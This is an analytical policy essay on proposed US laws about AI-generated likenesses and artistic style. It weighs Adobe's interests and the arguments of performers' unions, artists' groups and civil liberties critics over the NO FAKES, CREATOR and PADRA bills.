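In *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator* (September 2023), Meyer observed that the FAIR Act would benefit Adobe and its peers by making the impersonator the target instead of the tool's vendor. Copying a style alone generally isn't illegal for toolmakers or users, so the proposal would create a new liability for users rather than shift an existing one from toolmakers.

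In the blog post that Meyer was reporting on, Rao had already said that Adobe's own tool, Firefly, was less prone to imitating styles because Adobe had trained it on licensed stock images, openly licensed and public domain works, and "moderated generative AI content." According to Meyer's account of the post, the proposal was mainly aimed at tools trained on material from the web.

This defense only partly answers the objection. Under Rao's plan, an artist would sue the user of such a tool, not its maker. The maker would be affected indirectly, if customers worried about lawsuits switched to a product they considered safer, such as Firefly. Adobe was already promising to cover business customers' legal costs for copyright claims over Firefly's output. Firefly's training data also weakens the defense somewhat, since the AI-generated images in it can pass on styles that another company's model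 learned from the web.

Adobe had two further interests in the plan. Rao told the subcommittee that the company was testing a service that would let artists license their style to customers for a fee. Few people would pay for a style that anyone may copy for free, so a legal right in style would make that service more valuable. The plan also offered Congress an alternative to restricting AI training. When Tillis asked about paying copyright owners for training data, Rao answered that AI developers needed access to data and that a right against impersonation would address the harm most directly. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who testified alongside him, wanted developers to get artists' consent and pay them before training on their work.

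These interests help explain why Adobe wanted this particular claim. The proposal could still be good for artists, who would gain a claim they now lack.

The CREATOR Act would preserve most of the protection for toolmakers. The maker of a general-purpose AI system could be liable only if it intentionally configured the system to imitate a specific artist and also expressly marketed that ability. A company that tuned its model to one illustrator's work but never advertised it would not be liable. The bill would also bar suits based solely on how a company trained its model, although artists could still bring copyright claims. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the effort.

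These conditions matter in the example from Adobe's own blog post, in which an AI platform approached Fabiola Lara, a Philadelphia illustrator, with imitations of her work to show off its technology. If the platform only showed them to her, it may not have distributed or commercially exploited them. Lara would then have to prove both that the company had configured its system to imitate her and that its pitch amounted to express marketing.

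However, the shield does not favor Adobe over its competitors. A company that trained its model on scraped images would receive the same protection as one that paid for licenses, so any advantage for Firefly would have to come from customers' choices.

The bill would also put new duties on companies that host other people's pictures, including Adobe, which sells contributors' images through Adobe Stock. To qualify for the safe harbor, a service would have to name an agent for complaints, remove a picture promptly after a valid notice, and have a policy of terminating repeat violators' accounts. It wouldn't have to monitor uploads, but it would have to respond to disputes over style, which are harder to judge than whether a video shows a particular face. Representative Yvette Clarke, a cosponsor, suggested to Axios that an independent arbitrator assess such claims, but the bill doesn't create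 one.

Adobe faced a complaint of this kind in 2024, when it removed AI-generated images in the style of the photographer Ansel Adams from Adobe Stock after his estate objected, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Adobe's *Content Policy* prohibits contributors from using artists' names or phrases such as "in the style of" in their prompts, even if no buyer would be misled. The CREATOR Act might not have helped the estate. Adams died in 1984, so the initial ten years of protection would have ended in 1994, and the bill does not specify whether heirs could revive a right that would have expired before it became law.

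## How did creators' groups and civil liberties critics respond?

Performers' unions and record labels support the NO FAKES Act, while civil liberties groups oppose it as a threat to lawful speech. Very little of that dispute concerns Adobe. The bill's main critics do not mention the company, and none appears to have responded to its proposal for a right in artistic style. Visual artists' groups responded favorably to that idea when it reached Congress as the CREATOR Act in June 2026. In 2025, the International Trademark Association had objected to adding rights in style to trademark law.

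### The case for owning a voice and a face

SAG-AFTRA, the union for screen performers and broadcasters, bases its case on how its members earn a living. Its president, the actor Sean Astin, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that employers pay performers for the use of their voices and likenesses, but that "in the wild, we do not own them" (*Testimony of Sean Astin*). He wanted every American to own their voice and likeness as property, which suits performers because they can license property for a fee. Astin did not mention PADRA, a bill from the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, that would make a trademark claim easier instead of creating ownership.

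In February, SAG-AFTRA's general counsel argued in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* (Bennett, 2026) that the bill would close a "structural gap in American law" by creating the first federal intellectual property right in identity. The union also gathered more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026). On the page that hosted the letter, *Support the NO FAKES Act*, SAG-AFTRA invited the general public to sign and argued that deepfakes threaten high school students as well as public figures.

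The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes SAG-AFTRA and the record labels' trade group, the RIAA, backs the bill. The RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* predicts less litigation, because a site that hosts users' uploads could avoid liability by promptly removing unauthorized replicas. Civil liberties groups object to this incentive to remove content promptly.

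The bill would give a label with an exclusive contract for a singer's recordings its own right to sue over a replica, whether or not the singer agreed to the suit. If a singer tolerated a fan's imitation without authorizing it, the label might still sue the fan.

### Visual artists and the CREATOR Act

The CREATOR Act announcement from Yvette Clarke's office (2026) includes statements from the Graphic Artists Guild, the PLUS Coalition, the Business Software Alliance, Adobe and three individual artists. Illustrator Fabiola Lara and photographer Alexsey Reyes explicitly supported the bill. The Guild applauded the sponsors' "efforts" and the PLUS Coalition commended their "leadership," but neither asked Congress to pass the bill.

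Two of the three artists had ties to Adobe's campaign. Lara is the illustrator in Adobe's blog post, and photographer Andrew Scrivani said he had belonged to the Content Authenticity Initiative since it began. The list is therefore weak evidence of what artists without such ties think.

Nobody quoted in the announcement mentions AI training. The CREATOR Act covers outputs, so it does not require the consent and payment for training that the illustrator Karla Ortiz asked the Senate for in 2023. A company could train on an illustrator's whole portfolio, and she would have no claim under the act unless someone then imitated her style.

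The CREATOR Act might even make copyright claims over AI training harder to prove. An illustrator might want to use a model's imitations of her work as evidence that the developer trained it on that work, but under the House text, a model's ability to imitate an artist would not support any such inference. Under another provision, the bill would not affect copyright protection, so a court could apply the rule only in CREATOR Act cases, but the rule itself has no such limit.

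Adobe recommends Content Credentials as a way for artists to tell AI developers how they want their work used, but the CREATOR Act would not require developers to respect those wishes.

In *Will the CREATOR Act protect artists from AI theft?*, Conway (2026) reports that art lawyer Irina Tarsis called the bill "artist-friendly" but questioned how anyone would police a style. Tarsis also said the bill does not define how to identify a style, although it attempts to define one as visual elements that appear consistently in an artist's published work and that the public associates with that artist. That definition supports Conway's concern that famous artists would benefit most, because an illustrator who has a small following or often changes style would struggle to qualify.

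### Who would control the right?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the NO FAKES Act could cause people to lose control of their own faces. In June 2026 it joined the American Civil Liberties Union and eight other organizations in a letter urging the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill as written. The groups warned that a background actor who signs a release on set, or a user who clicks through a platform's terms of service, could give up rights for years. In *Tell Congress*, a post for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) predicted that studios and record labels would demand such rights in their contracts.

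The 2026 Senate text partly addresses this by limiting licenses. A vague clause in a website's terms would probably not describe the intended uses specifically enough. But the bill does not rule out electronic signatures, so a click could count if the description were specific enough. The bill also does not stop an employer from asking for a new license whenever the ten-year limit runs out. A union contract can replace these limits, so the background actor's protection might depend on what the union had negotiated.

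Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, had raised the same concern about the first draft. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2024), she argued that broad licenses could increase deception because the public could not tell whether an authorized replica was expressing the person's own views. The ten-year limit does not address that problem.

Critics also object to the right continuing after death. EFF's campaign page *Tell Congress* warns that it could "potentially last forever," but the 2026 text ends it no later than 70 years after death. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, makes a more accurate objection. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, written about the 2025 version, argues that families would gain lasting influence over how history portrays public figures. That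 concern is still fair, because an estate can renew the right by keeping old recordings on sale. In Ramsey's view, a right meant to protect performers' livelihoods should end at death, because performers cannot lose work after they die.

Some critics doubt that Congress needs to create a new property right. *AI and Digital Replicas*, a position paper from the technology policy group Public Knowledge, recommends using existing law against commercial exploitation, along with federal legislation to harmonize state rights of publicity. FIRE notes that fraud and defamation law already apply to AI-generated speech. This argument works well for the faked recording of the Baltimore principal, which damaged his reputation, but less well for a new song in a singer's cloned voice that doesn't defame anyone or advertise anything.

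### Removal before a court rules

FIRE calls the NO FAKES Act's takedown system a "digital heckler's veto" because one complaint could get lawful speech removed before a judge considered it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites studies that found between 5 and 70 percent of copyright takedown notices were improper. That range is too wide to predict an error rate for the bill, but even 5 percent would mean many wrongful removals on a large site.

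The penalties largely determine whether a platform would risk leaving a disputed parody online. EFF objects that the bill does not protect a platform that wrongly judges something to be satire, parody, commentary or news. The bill's text supports this objection, because its leniency toward reasonable mistakes covers whether the material is a digital replica, but not whether an exemption applies.

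The Cato Institute repeats an industry group's estimate that about 1,300 uploads could expose a service to more than $1 billion in damages. That estimate assumes the maximum of $750,000 per work, which applies to services that made no good-faith effort to comply. At the $25,000 rate for other services, it would take 40,000 works to reach $1 billion. But the bill does not settle whether a platform that knowingly keeps a disputed parody online still qualifies for the lower rate, and a cautious company would probably remove the parody.

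Critics also overstate the filtering requirement. Trendacosta writes that platforms would have to look for "anything that might be a digital replica." The 2026 text requires only fingerprint matching, and a fingerprint must be effectively certain not to match a different file. That should allow a new parody of the same person, though it would still block someone from reposting the identical clip to criticize it.

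The sponsors' main procedural response to critics was the counter-notice system they added in 2026. Senator Coons called the bill a "real compromise," Mollenkamp reported in *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. Senator Padilla said the text had improved substantially, but he still wanted changes to platforms' obligations. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the counter-notice system "unworkable."

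The procedure is lopsided because a person demanding removal can sign electronically, while the person who posted the material needs a notary to respond. Ramsey had recommended counter-notices partly because impostors might send complaints claiming to own someone's likeness. The bill's notary requirement doesn't stop those impostors, because it applies only to people responding to complaints.

The bill also makes anonymous parody difficult, since a counter-notice must include an address. Even users who never contest a removal could lose their anonymity, because the bill lets court clerks issue subpoenas to identify them. The Cato Institute notes that courts usually require evidence, a weighing of free speech interests, or both before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

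Trendacosta says the remedies for bad-faith takedowns "lack the teeth" to deter malicious complaints. That understates the $25,000 minimum penalty for a knowingly false notice, but the user would normally have to sue to collect it, and many people whose videos are taken down will not hire a lawyer.

### Satire, history and classroom videos

FIRE illustrated its objection to the 2025 bill with the example of a fourth-grade teacher who shows an AI-generated Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 text's exclusion for nonprofit schools largely resolves that example, but an independent history channel that earns advertising revenue would still have to rely on the general exemptions.

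The exemption for documentaries and historical works does not cover a replica that falsely suggests the person took part. FIRE argues that this condition negates the exemption, because any realistic recreation could give that impression. But a realistic recreation need not do so if the context makes clear that it is a recreation. Filmmakers may not be able to rely on a label, however, because the bill rules out disclosure as a defense and does not specify whether a label can still help show that viewers were not misled.

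The bill exempts satire, parody and criticism only if they are "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest," and the Cato Institute observes that the First Amendment imposes neither condition. At the committee's session, Senator Peter Welch defended the bill as a way to stop an AI-generated advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, one of its House cosponsors, arguing that the ad "was not satire." The bill does not make liability depend on deception, so politicians could use it against harsh criticism that fooled nobody as well as against fakes that deceive voters.

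The RIAA replies that the bill expressly protects uses such as news reporting and satire. In a statement quoted by Fox News, SAG-AFTRA also accepts that control over digital clones "cannot harm the freedom of expression our industry relies upon." However, the bill exempts only the uses it lists, not all protected speech. Defendants could still invoke the First Amendment, but only in court, after the takedown.

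Ramsey made the most developed constitutional argument against the draft. A law that restricts noncommercial speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Films and songs count as noncommercial speech even when companies sell them. Ramsey thought the draft failed this test because it created one broad legal claim to cover several different harms and did not require proof that anyone was misled.

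She proposed separate claims for deceptive impersonation, sexually explicit deepfakes and replicas that replace living performers, and possibly a fourth for the commercial value of a person's identity. For the performers' claim, she relied on a 1977 Supreme Court case in which a human cannonball sued a television station for broadcasting his entire act. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station.

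The 2026 text matches several of her smaller suggestions, including an exemption for teaching, a takedown system with counter-notices and a requirement of actual knowledge for most defendants. But it keeps the single broad claim and does not require a showing of deception, so her main objection still applies.

### Which objections reach the bills Adobe backed?

PADRA avoids most of them because it covers only replicas used with goods or services and creates no takedown system. Its focus on confusion also resembles the deception claim that Ramsey recommended, although the bill would presume confusion.

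The International Trademark Association's 2025 resolution *Legislation On Deep Fakes (Digital Replicas)* supports a balanced presumption of this kind, provided that defendants can rebut it and the law protects due process and fair use. The association also notes that PADRA would treat digital replicas as intellectual property under Section 230. Platforms could therefore lose their usual immunity and might remove advertisements too readily, even without a formal takedown rule.

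The CREATOR Act is much more open than the NO FAKES Act to the objection about signing away one's identity, because an artist could sell the right outright. Under its takedown system, a notice can be valid without a signature or a statement that the sender represents the artist. Its counter-notice is easier to use and requires no notary, but a platform may still decline to restore the picture. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the bill has no special subpoena procedure for identifying anonymous users.

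Civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Adobe supported. They shared its aim of removing nonconsensual intimate images but warned that its 48-hour deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful material without checking it. The law has no counter-notice process and no specific penalty for false complaints. However, it covers a much narrower subject than the NO FAKES Act, and Public Knowledge favors effective takedown systems for nonconsensual intimate images.

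Labeling bills raise fewer of these problems because they do not let one person suppress another's work. Public Knowledge recommends investing in tools that authenticate genuine media, a position close to Adobe's case for Content Credentials.

### The special problem of owning a style

Many artists can share a style, unlike a face or voice, which belongs to an identifiable person. Ramsey wanted any federal right of publicity to exclude style in music, acting, art and other fields, so that Elvis impersonators would not become liable for looking and sounding like Elvis. In her testimony, she mentioned the July 2023 hearing at which Adobe had proposed the FAIR Act, but not the company or its plan. Trendacosta wrongly attributes a right in "general style" to the NO FAKES Act, which covers only voice and visual likeness, so the objection applies instead to the bills Adobe favored.

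INTA's February 2025 resolution comes closest to criticizing one of them. It opposes new trademark rights in "characteristics of creative works such as artistic style elements," wording that closely follows PADRA's definition of a digital replica. It discusses PADRA by name elsewhere but never mentions Adobe.

The association argued that courts have no established rules for where one artist's style ends, and that a company planning a new logo or advertisement would have to check it against existing artistic styles as well as trademarks. It also expected conflicts with international trademark obligations. It did not object to artists using current trademark law when a copied style contributes to confusion about who made or approved a product.

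The resolution predates the CREATOR Act by more than a year and does not directly apply to it, because that bill would create a right separate from trademark law. Advertisers would also have less to check under the bill, since they would not be liable if they never set out to imitate a particular artist. It would be harder to decide where a style ends. If two illustrators drew in similar styles and a customer asked an AI system to imitate one of them, a court would have to decide which features the public associated with that illustrator alone, or whether shared features could count. The bill requires only that the public associate the features with an artist, who need not be the only one to use them.
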